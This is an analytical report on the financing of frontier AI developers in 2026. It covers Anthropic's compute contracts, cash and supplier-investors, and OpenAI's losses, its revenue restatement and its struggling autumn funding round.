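The cloud figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which uses the amended prospectus of November 2. The SpaceX total comes from Forlini's account of the October filing, and the Broadcom total from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), which describes an earlier confidential draft. Each yearly average is the contract's total divided by its length in years.

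| Partner | Amount | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | Apr 2026 – Jul 2033 | $16.5bn | Pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 – Apr 2036 | $11.0bn | Pays any shortfall; can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | Nov 2026 – Jun 2033 | $6.7bn | Only over a breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
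| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 – 2029 | about $33bn | 90 days' notice under the original deal |
| Broadcom-linked chip leases | $161.2bn | five years, if all match the first lease | about $32bn | Only after a default |

The three cloud companies have the longest contracts, but SpaceX and the chip leases cost nearly twice as much per year. The SpaceX agreement also grew the fastest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that the May terms were $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments at first while the capacity came online. The possible total rose to $84.5 billion by the September draft and $120.5 billion by late October. Either side could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if sales fall, but it also lets SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, take the machines back.

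Smaller contracts make up the rest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, puts the contracts with two cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, at up to $86 billion together. Forkast lists a six-year, $10 billion deal for hydro-powered capacity in Norway. Cape Fear Advisors found a $6.8 billion deal in a CoreWeave press release. The deal appears in none of CoreWeave's securities filings, so even a careful count from public records can miss a contract.

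### Why the published totals differ

Reporters have estimated Anthropic's commitments at between $475 billion and $900 billion. The totals cover different contracts, and Anthropic kept signing new ones as the reports came out.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | September 29 | Six partners in the confidential draft: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX's xAI, the Broadcom-linked leases and AMD |
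| $475bn | October 26 | Cloud purchases only, at newer and higher amounts, with Nscale and Lambda included |
| $750bn | October 21–26 | Cloud purchases and chip leases, plus up to $150bn that was still under negotiation |
| about $800bn | October 28 | A round figure for everything in the October filing |
| $895.4bn | November 2 | All signed purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
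| $900.9bn | November 10 | The same, updated |

The $518 billion total consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $84.5 billion for xAI, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases and about $20 billion for AMD. Kahn's $475 billion total includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Nscale and Lambda account for nearly all of the rest. Kahn's total is more recent but smaller because it leaves out the chip leases.

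Parekh's breakdown of the $750 billion includes up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic had not yet signed. These are probably for extra Google computing from 2028 to 2031, estimated in the filing at $125 billion to $150 billion. Kahn's $475 billion, the $161.2 billion of leases and the top of that range add up to $786 billion, close to Mowshowitz's rough figure of $800 billion. Without the unsigned deals, the total is $636 billion, close to the $630 billion that Tully reported in October.

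The November total is the most complete, but actual spending could be lower or higher. Walker (2026), in *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI infrastructure commitments*, notes that $213.8 billion of it belongs to contracts that one side can end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. The total also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under contracts without a fixed price.

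Of the $69.8 billion due in the year after September 30, only $4.3 billion falls under contracts with such conditions. That is less than four months of payments to SpaceX at the original price, so either most of the SpaceX contract falls outside this category or the later SpaceX deals are harder to leave than the first. The difference matters because SpaceX accounts for about a third of the yearly cost of the five contracts in the table.

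### What the contracts cost each year

Half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Ward gives $70.7 billion for the first 12 months and $451.6 billion for the whole period from October 2026 to December 2030. The average over the roughly 19 years to the end of 2045 is about $47 billion a year, which understates the early payments.

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2026 – Sept 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
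| Oct 2027 – Dec 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year. Under its compute contracts, that annual spending triples by the end of the decade.

The revenue this requires depends on Anthropic's other costs. In the third quarter, its expenses apart from computing and the one large donation charge came to about $5.6 billion, or $22 billion a year. If those never grew, Anthropic would need about $140 billion of revenue a year between late 2027 and 2030 to break even. If computing instead stayed at its third-quarter share, 58 cents of every dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so sales would have to roughly double in the first case and triple in the second.

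Customers have promised to pay very little of this. At the end of September, contracted revenue still to come was $13.8 billion, up from the $10.8 billion that Kahn reports for June. That would pay for about ten weeks of the first year's computing.

Customers' past spending is more reassuring than their contracts. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying roughly nine times as much. Around 250 customers had each paid more than $10 million over the previous 12 months. A company that has rebuilt its software process around an agent will not drop it in a week, but it could move to a rival's agent, and coding tools that offer several models make that easy. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to customers that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, giving up some revenue to make the rest more certain.

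Anthropic's other protection is its cash. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sale and the strategic partners' purchases should add about $105 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace and other costs stayed flat, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion and spend about $547 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Its $237 billion of cash would cover most of the $259 billion gap and run out sometime in 2030.

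So the contracts do not require immediate growth. Anthropic could disappoint for three years and still pay, even if it could not exit any of them. But it could do so only because investors had already provided more than $200 billion, which they did because they expected growth.

### Ordering capacity before knowing demand

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the risk of committing to computing before the sales arrive in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total commitment of $5 trillion. But if revenue then came in at $800 billion, he said, nothing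 could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the expected growth came a year late.

Ordering too little compute also costs money. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth but not for another tenfold year. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion, above the roughly $68 billion that tenfold growth would have produced by then. This helps explain why it needed so much expensive short-term compute in the third quarter.

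He also gave a simplified example of how an order turns into profit or loss. A developer pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue. The "as forecast" row below is his example. The other rows extend it, assuming the same $3 of revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers and no other costs.

| Demand | Serving compute | Left for research | Revenue | Profit |
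|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90bn | $30bn | $70bn | $90bn | −$10bn |
| $150bn, as forecast | $50bn | $50bn | $150bn | $50bn |
| $240bn | $80bn | $20bn | $240bn | $140bn |
| $360bn | $100bn | $0 | $300bn | $200bn |

In the last row, the developer turns away $60 billion of orders and has no machines left for research. In the first row, it loses money but has more computing for research than it planned. As Amodei put it, a developer that overestimates demand trains stronger models and makes no profit.

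This changes the one-dollar test in the short run. Once a developer has ordered its capacity, a lost dollar of sales frees some serving compute that researchers can use, instead of reducing development compute. In the example, each lost dollar adds 33 cents of research computing. At Anthropic's recent serving costs, it would add about 15 cents. The score is therefore slightly negative as long as the developer has cash to pay its bills. However, the extra research computing is worth less than it costs. Amodei argued that returns to research computing diminish quickly at this scale, so raising research's share of capacity from 50% to 70% would allow a model only about 1.4 times larger.

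Revenue also affects whether a developer can place its next order for computing. Amodei said that no company spends all of its computing on training because one without revenue "couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals" and couldn't buy more for the following year. He runs a company that depends on revenue, so he may overstate how widely this applies. But he was describing supplier terms that he negotiates himself.

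How much to order is a standard problem in the theory of inventories. The textbook rule is to add capacity until the chance that demand falls short of it equals

U / (U + O)

where U is the profit lost on each dollar of capacity too few and O is the loss on each dollar too many. In Amodei's example, a missing dollar of serving compute costs $2 of profit and an unused one wastes $1. The rule gives two-thirds, so the developer should order so much that it expects to have spare capacity two years out of three.

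That rule suits a shop, which can average out many bad weeks, but a developer that goes bankrupt has no later chance to recover the loss. Ward reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times in ten, and makes sure it could still meet its obligations in that scenario.

If Anthropic follows this policy, the size of its orders depends more on how far revenue could fall in a bad year than on its average forecast. A developer with steadier customers would order more than another with the same expected revenue. Amodei told Patel that businesses are less fickle than consumers and that Anthropic's higher margins give it more room for error. A dollar of revenue from coding customers would then support more future computing than a dollar from chatbot subscribers, although coding customers' right to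 leave at short notice weakens the argument.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Several of the companies that sell computing to Anthropic have bought its shares or promised to. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In April 2026 it agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that in the same agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar deal from November 2025, in which Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion alongside Anthropic's $30 billion cloud commitment. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity.

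| Supplier | Investment, at most | Anthropic's spending commitment | Investment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $33bn | at least $110.0bn | 30% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $15bn | at least $44.9bn | 33% |
| AMD | $5bn | more than $20bn | 25% or less |

When Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, the cash returns to Amazon. In effect, Amazon has exchanged computing time, which takes real chips and electricity to supply, for shares in Anthropic. Anthropic gets computing capacity without needing customers' money, and the research it does with that capacity is real.

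The deal can mislead outsiders because Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud sales, which its shareholders may take as evidence of demand for AI, although Amazon supplied the money. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of the $578 billion of contracted future sales that Amazon's cloud business reported in September. If shareholders reward Amazon for those contracts, and Amazon builds more data centres in response, part of the AI boom depends on an order that Amazon helped to fund.

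This effect is limited because suppliers have promised much less than Anthropic owes. Even if all $53 billion in the table were still to come, it would cover about 12% of the payments due by the end of 2030. Forlini lists another $77 billion of possible financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic would have to repay any loans. At least two-thirds of what Anthropic owes each supplier in the table has to come from other investors or from customers. The suppliers' shares in Anthropic will also be worth little in the end unless its customers pay.

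The arrangement gives suppliers influence that a pension fund would not have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude, resell it to their own customers and build models that compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, and that they learn much about its plans from its orders. Their stock gives them little formal control, however. According to the cover of Anthropic's *S-1*, strategic partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares.

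### Whether lenders will pay for the growth

Epoch AI thinks money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, because lenders committed nearly $50 billion to the chip lease and the five data centres, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom describe the chip lease as the first in a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for several developers by 2028. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, including a second deal that was still preliminary, so the market seems to be growing as Epoch AI expected.

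Strong evidence indicates that lenders did not require Anthropic to have the revenue before lending, so a developer's current sales do not limit how much others will borrow on its behalf.

The $34.5 billion of chip debt is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own credit. Broadcom stands behind $30 billion of it, so for that portion lenders were largely judging whether Broadcom would pay. They took direct exposure to Anthropic on only the remaining $4.5 billion, or 13%. Support from a large company also doesn't guarantee cheap borrowing. The debt at Lake Mariner, the New York site among the five, carries 7.75% interest even though Google has promised to back the rent.

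Scale is another difficulty. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, including its servers, at $38 billion, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, 15 times what lenders provided in the case study. Broadcom and Google cannot guarantee unlimited amounts, and Dina reports that Broadcom has itself sought $60 billion of debt to pay for its chips.

Epoch AI's argument also depends on revenue more than its headline suggests. Over five years, the rent that repays the lenders has to come mostly from sales. Epoch AI cites the rise in Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months to argue that developers could finance much larger projects if growth continues. It says little about what lenders would do if they stopped expecting that growth. Because the growth comes largely from coding customers, a fall in coding revenue is the most likely reason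 they would stop expecting it.

### Whether chips are the real limit

If the world cannot make enough chips, more money would not buy the industry as a whole more computing, so coding revenue would not limit how much it gets. Anthropic took roughly this view in its draft prospectus, telling investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A company about to sell shares has a reason to describe its market as short of supply, but Anthropic was also willing to pay a premium for short-term capacity while it held plenty of cash, which fits that view.

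Amodei told Patel that the industry was building roughly 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, and that he expected this to roughly triple each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028. He put the cost of each gigawatt at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, the $117 billion a year that Anthropic owes from late 2027 would rent between 8 and 12 gigawatts. When Patel asked why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of computing for 2027, Amodei answered first that nobody could produce it, and then that Anthropic would go bankrupt if demand came a year late. Either the limit on supply or the risk of bankruptcy would have been enough to rule out an order of that size.

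Memory chips are one place where supply looks tight. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in its May 2026 analysis, up from 52% in early 2024. This rise only suggests scarcity, because designs that use more memory per chip would also increase the share. Delays are more direct evidence of tight supply, and Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned.

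During a shortage, the number of chips a single developer gets depends partly on what it can pay. Anthropic was short of machines in the spring of 2026, and in May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computers that already existed. The deal moved chips from one company to another, because Anthropic could pay for them, without adding to the world's supply that month. When supply is fixed, revenue therefore still affects each developer's share. If Anthropic alone lost coding revenue, its own work would slow and other companies could use the machines it gave up. An offer to pay may not be enough, however, since a supplier with its own models can keep its chips when it needs them.

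Over a longer period, the two limits are hard to separate, because chipmakers and data-centre builders expand when they have firm orders, and many of them borrow against those orders. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build facilities, and that capacity could arrive late, or never, if that finance became scarce or expensive. To a developer, this would look like a shortage of computing, even though lenders' doubts about future sales had caused it. Chip supply can explain why extra revenue would have bought little more computing in 2026, but supply in 2029 will depend partly on the orders that developers place now. Anthropic sizes its orders by the revenue it expects even in a bad year.

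## OpenAI: capital raised ahead of revenue

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depends on investors far more than Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from customers covered about 43% of OpenAI's operating costs and 97% of Anthropic's. That autumn OpenAI sought $30 billion from investors, and by early December it had secured about $11 billion. The shortfall is a rare chance to test whether investors allocate capital according to revenue.

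### Capital before customers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that ran on donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI first sold access to its models in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more, shortly before OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions.

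Sales were too small to explain any of these investments. Microsoft had a second motive, since OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud and let Microsoft build them into its products.

Revenue then grew quickly but stayed below costs. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026. The company's 2025 accounts showed that customers paid for about 38% of that year's costs.

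In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of about $850 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the total as investor commitments. Some of the money, including $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion, depended on later conditions.

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue and growth rate imply first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion. The March round brought in about $5.40 for each dollar of annualized revenue, more than three times what Anthropic raised per dollar in February or May. Investors were paying for something other than current sales, and the two largest suppliers among them could expect some of the money back as orders.

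### Revenue, losses and cash in 2026

OpenAI is private and publishes no quarterly accounts. The figures below are unaudited and come from documents that it showed investors and that journalists obtained. Most appear in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the cost row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
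| Costs before stock pay | $16.8bn | $20.9bn |
| Operating loss before stock pay | $10.1bn | $10.9bn |
| Stock pay | – | $2.6bn |
| Operating loss | – | $13.5bn |

News reports give two different losses for the same quarter because only the larger one includes stock pay. OpenAI's own "adjusted" loss leaves out the shares it gives to staff, as the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. Stock pay uses no cash, so the smaller loss better shows how fast OpenAI spends its savings, and the larger one better shows what its work costs.

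Costs excluding stock pay rose by $4.1 billion between the two quarters, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The loss grew in dollars but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI kept adding costs and revenue in those proportions, its loss per dollar of revenue would keep falling, but it would never break even.

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, calculates that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. The gap of $13 billion in a single quarter is more informative than the ratio, which means little when one loss is close to zero. The gap also doesn't depend on how the two companies record sales through cloud partners, since that choice changes revenue and expenses by the same amount.

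OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026, which is consistent with a cash-like loss of nearly $11 billion a quarter. In the autumn it reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. At the current burn rate, that would last about 2.9 years, until late 2029. If the total includes Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the remaining $95 billion would last 2.1 years.

The burn is unlikely to stay at $45 billion a year, because OpenAI has planned for much more computing. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, some under preliminary agreements. In February 2026 the company gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion in computing costs through 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year, or 2.4 times its total run-rate revenue in September. If the burn doubled to $90 billion a year,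 $130 billion would last 17 months.

So OpenAI can pay for its present work for years without new investors, but its plan requires either revenue several times today's or further funding rounds the size of March's.

### The autumn funding round

OpenAI had already postponed its public listing when it began raising money in the autumn. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). At the end of September, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

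By October 25, the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round, and that OpenAI still aimed to raise up to $30 billion. OpenAI gave investors until Friday, October 30, to commit. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors reduced their amounts instead, and the company lowered its target to up to $20 billion. It also planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals.

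A week later OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation in a first close, in which the investors who are ready sign while the round stays open for others (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It struggled to raise the rest of the $20 billion round. On December 1 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had extended the deadline and now planned to list in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) repeats one adviser's remark that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting".

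OpenAI's executives describe the round differently. *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar called it unplanned and opportunistic at an event on November 16. In this account, investors got in touch after a newspaper wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money. Altman added that investors were more optimistic about AI than journalists.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Investors may well have approached OpenAI first, and OpenAI may then have sought more than they wanted to invest. But a company that is only accepting offers has no need to extend a deadline or press its existing shareholders, and Friar had a reason to play down the difficulty while the round was open. Several people close to the deal also described weak demand, whereas the claim that the round was unplanned comes from the seller.

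### The run-rate correction

In September, OpenAI indicated to investors that its run-rate revenue was approaching $70 billion. On October 8, after the funding round had started but before the price cut, news came out that the figure was nearly $50 billion.

OpenAI's revenue had not fallen. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through cloud partners. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the $70 billion figure included the partners' share because investors had asked for a number they could compare with Anthropic's. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) nevertheless treats the change as a $20 billion plunge, and some investors may have read it the same way.

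If partner sales explain the whole adjustment, partners kept about $20 billion a year out of total sales of $70 billion. That would be 29% if every OpenAI sale had gone through a partner, but many customers pay OpenAI directly, so partners must have kept a larger share of the sales they handled. Reuters calculated that Anthropic gives up about 16% on such sales. The $70 billion figure therefore made OpenAI's sales look like Anthropic's while leaving out how much less OpenAI keeps of each partner sale. The $50 billion figure is more useful for working out who pays for research.

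*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. That would require 40% growth in three months from September's pace of about $50 billion.

Quarterly revenue would be a late indicator of whether OpenAI was on course. Revenue of $10 billion between July and September is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but the annual pace in September was already $50 billion. If sales then stayed flat, fourth-quarter revenue would still be $12.5 billion, up 25% from the third quarter. An investor deciding in November would need monthly figures to tell whether sales were still growing.

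### Did investors ration capital by revenue?

If investors supplied money in proportion to revenue, OpenAI should have been able to raise it more easily in the autumn than in the spring. The table uses annualized first-quarter revenue for March and the September run rate for the autumn.

| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, per year | $23bn | $50bn |
| Valuation | about $850bn | $1,250bn |
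| Valuation as a multiple of revenue | 37 | 25 |
| Capital committed | $122bn | $11bn by early December |
| Capital per dollar of yearly revenue | $5.40 | $0.22 |

OpenAI's revenue more than doubled while the capital investors offered it fell by about 90%, which no simple rule linking capital to current sales can explain. The quarterly results don't fit such a rule either. On November 10, OpenAI told investors that revenue had jumped by nearly half, its best growth of the year, but three weeks later the funding round was still short of its target.

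OpenAI's valuation fell proportionally less than its revenue figure after the correction. The company had been asking for $1.4 trillion, which was 20 times the $70 billion in revenue that investors had heard about in September and the same multiple that Anthropic had from February onwards. At that multiple, the corrected figure would have implied a valuation of $1 trillion, but the valuation fell only 11%, to $1.25 trillion. That is about 18 times the original $70 billion, slightly below Anthropic's multiple in its November share sale. Sophisticated investors seem to have understood that the correction was mostly about accounting, though they might still have trusted the company less.

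A weaker version of the idea is still plausible. Investors may compare revenue with spending, and may pay more attention to the comparison once a rival has better figures. Landymore reports that investors complained in the autumn about how fast OpenAI was using up cash and how little it disclosed. In March they could believe that every frontier developer lost money on this scale. By November Anthropic had published accounts showing 70% more revenue and almost no loss, and OpenAI's losses looked more specific to the company than typical of the industry.

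### Price, rivals and falling shares

The shortfall shows how much money investors would supply at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but not how much they would have supplied at $1 trillion, and OpenAI did not lower its valuation that far. Economists usually use "rationing" to mean that a borrower or seller can't get funds even on worse terms, and there is no sign of that here.

Accepting a lower valuation would have diluted OpenAI's owners only slightly more. Selling $20 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation means giving up 1.6% of the company, compared with about 2.4% at March's valuation. A company that needed the money to keep its researchers working would readily accept that difference, but OpenAI preferred to leave the round open.

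OpenAI had reasons to defend the price. Staff hold shares, and a lower price would make their pay worth less. Pejic argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", in which a listing below its last private valuation would raise too little cash and damage the confidence in its future that later fundraising depends on. Friar put the autumn round's valuation at almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), so that round was not a down round. The problem would arise in 2027 if public investors offered less than private investors had just paid.

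Anthropic's share sale, which raised more than $100 billion in the middle of OpenAI's round, is probably the most important competing explanation. A fund with a fixed amount to invest in AI developers had less left for OpenAI if it bought Anthropic shares, which it could resell the next day and which came with several hundred pages of disclosure. One investor with stakes in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the sale. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, when many had expected $2 trillion, also made OpenAI look expensive at $1.25 trillion, given its larger losses.

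Shares in AI companies were also falling. They dropped sharply on October 30, the day of OpenAI's deadline, after several large technology companies gave capital spending figures below analysts' estimates. *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost about 14% and its rival AMD about 13% on November 20. Investors were also worried about stricter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. The general mood can explain why investors hesitated at the end of October, but it cannot explain everything, because Anthropic sold more shares than planned, above its price range, in the same weak market.

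The effect of safety problems and lawsuits on investors is harder to assess. *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) noted on October 2 that OpenAI had scrapped plans for a rollout of its Astra model over safety concerns. The lost or delayed sales could have worried investors even if they didn't care about safety. California sued OpenAI over its safeguards on November 16, more than two weeks after investors had trimmed their commitments. The suit came too late to cause the cut to $20 billion, but it may have discouraged later buyers. Altman gave safety decisions as one reason to be wary of going public during a volatile period.

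All of this happened within about ten weeks, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed. The comparison with Anthropic indicates that something specific to OpenAI kept buyers away. The possible causes are its losses, its disclosure, its legal and safety troubles, and the price it asked for a stake that investors could not easily sell. Low revenue is only an indirect cause, because it adds to the losses.

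The shortfall has changed little so far. The first close was $9 billion below the reduced target, enough to cover about ten weeks of cash burn at the 2026 rate, and $19 billion below the original target, enough to cover five months. OpenAI already had years of spending in reserve, so it had no need to cut anything. The round is therefore much better evidence of investors' attitudes than of whether a shortage of capital slows development.

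### The turn to business customers

OpenAI grew by selling to consumers. It has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each supply about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Consumer revenue in the third quarter works out to roughly $17 a month per paying user, or somewhat more if the user count includes business accounts. At that price, it takes about 50,000 subscribers to match one business that spends $10 million a year, and Anthropic has around 250 customers of that size. OpenAI also needs computing to serve the majority of ChatGPT users, who pay nothing.

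OpenAI's main product for programmers is Codex, a coding agent launched in May 2025. By March 2026, more than 2 million people were using it each week. The public investor figures don't separate Codex from other sales to businesses, so coding's share of revenue is less certain for OpenAI than for Anthropic. It is unlikely to be much above half, because businesses supply only about half of OpenAI's revenue and also buy many products other than coding tools. Some programmers, however, pay for Codex through personal ChatGPT subscriptions.

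Business sales have driven most of the recent growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. If they rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, they accounted for three-quarters of the increase in revenue, and consumer revenue grew by less than a fifth.

Executives had explained the change to staff earlier in the year. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees to stop being distracted by side projects and focus on productivity, especially for businesses. Simo called Anthropic's success with those customers a wake-up call. That month OpenAI also announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app.

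This is better evidence than most that customers influence what a developer builds. OpenAI wasn't short of money, since it was completing the largest private funding round in history at the time. It moved people and chips towards coding and office agents because a competitor had shown that businesses would pay for them. Simo was also speaking to employees to redirect their work, not to impress investors. A shortage of computing power may have contributed, since video uses a great deal of it, but that would better explain why OpenAI closed Sora than why it chose business software as the replacement.

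Investors' money probably helped win the new customers. Bloomberg credited the third-quarter rebound to new models, a bigger push into agents and aggressive price cuts, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also reports. A company that loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in can afford price cuts only while outside capital covers the loss. Anthropic cut its own prices in the same quarter. By funding price cuts, capital invested in one developer can reduce another's coding revenue, and it partly subsidizes the customers who benefit.

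OpenAI still trails in this market. Pejic cites an estimate by the venture firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on API access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimate excludes subscriptions and much of what Google sells in larger packages, but the two companies' revenue figures are also consistent with Anthropic being ahead.

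Advertising gives OpenAI a source of revenue that doesn't depend on agents. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called the idea unsettling and a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This was a strong start, since Claude Code took about as long to reach the same rate after its full release.

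But the $1 billion from advertising is about 2% of OpenAI's run-rate revenue and less than 3% of its expected cash burn. Advertising would have to grow 20-fold to replace the roughly $20 billion a year that businesses were paying in the third quarter. Advertisers also pay for people's attention to a chat window, and an agent that works alone on a company's software for eight hours attracts none. If advertising replaced coding revenue dollar for dollar, OpenAI's research budget could stay the same, but the company would have less reason to spend it on autonomous agents.

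### What keeps the capital coming

OpenAI could continue its current work for some time after losing its coding customers. Suppose it lost all its business revenue, which is $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and its costs did not fall. Its yearly burn would rise from $45 billion to $65 billion, and $130 billion would last two years instead of almost three. The score on the one-dollar test would be close to zero for that period if OpenAI chose to keep spending. This scenario overstates the loss, because OpenAI would save the cost of serving its business customers, and coding is only part of what they buy.

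OpenAI could build up such a reserve because investors have repeatedly funded models before anyone knew how much revenue they would bring in. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI had almost no sales, so Microsoft judged the company by its research. Raising money this way became harder as OpenAI grew. One investor with its own reasons to invest can provide $1 billion, but raising $122 billion takes several of the world's largest companies, and OpenAI will probably have to raise the next sum of that size on the stock market.

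Public investors will ask for more evidence than Microsoft did. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts before it lists, and buyers will compare them with Anthropic's. A listing may also release money from earlier investors, since reports at the time of the March round said that Amazon's conditional $35 billion depended partly on an IPO. Friar said the company might list earlier if growth held up, which shows that its managers also see revenue as the way into the public market. Brockman's figures for business sales and agents were central to their case to investors in November, when they were trying to fill the round.

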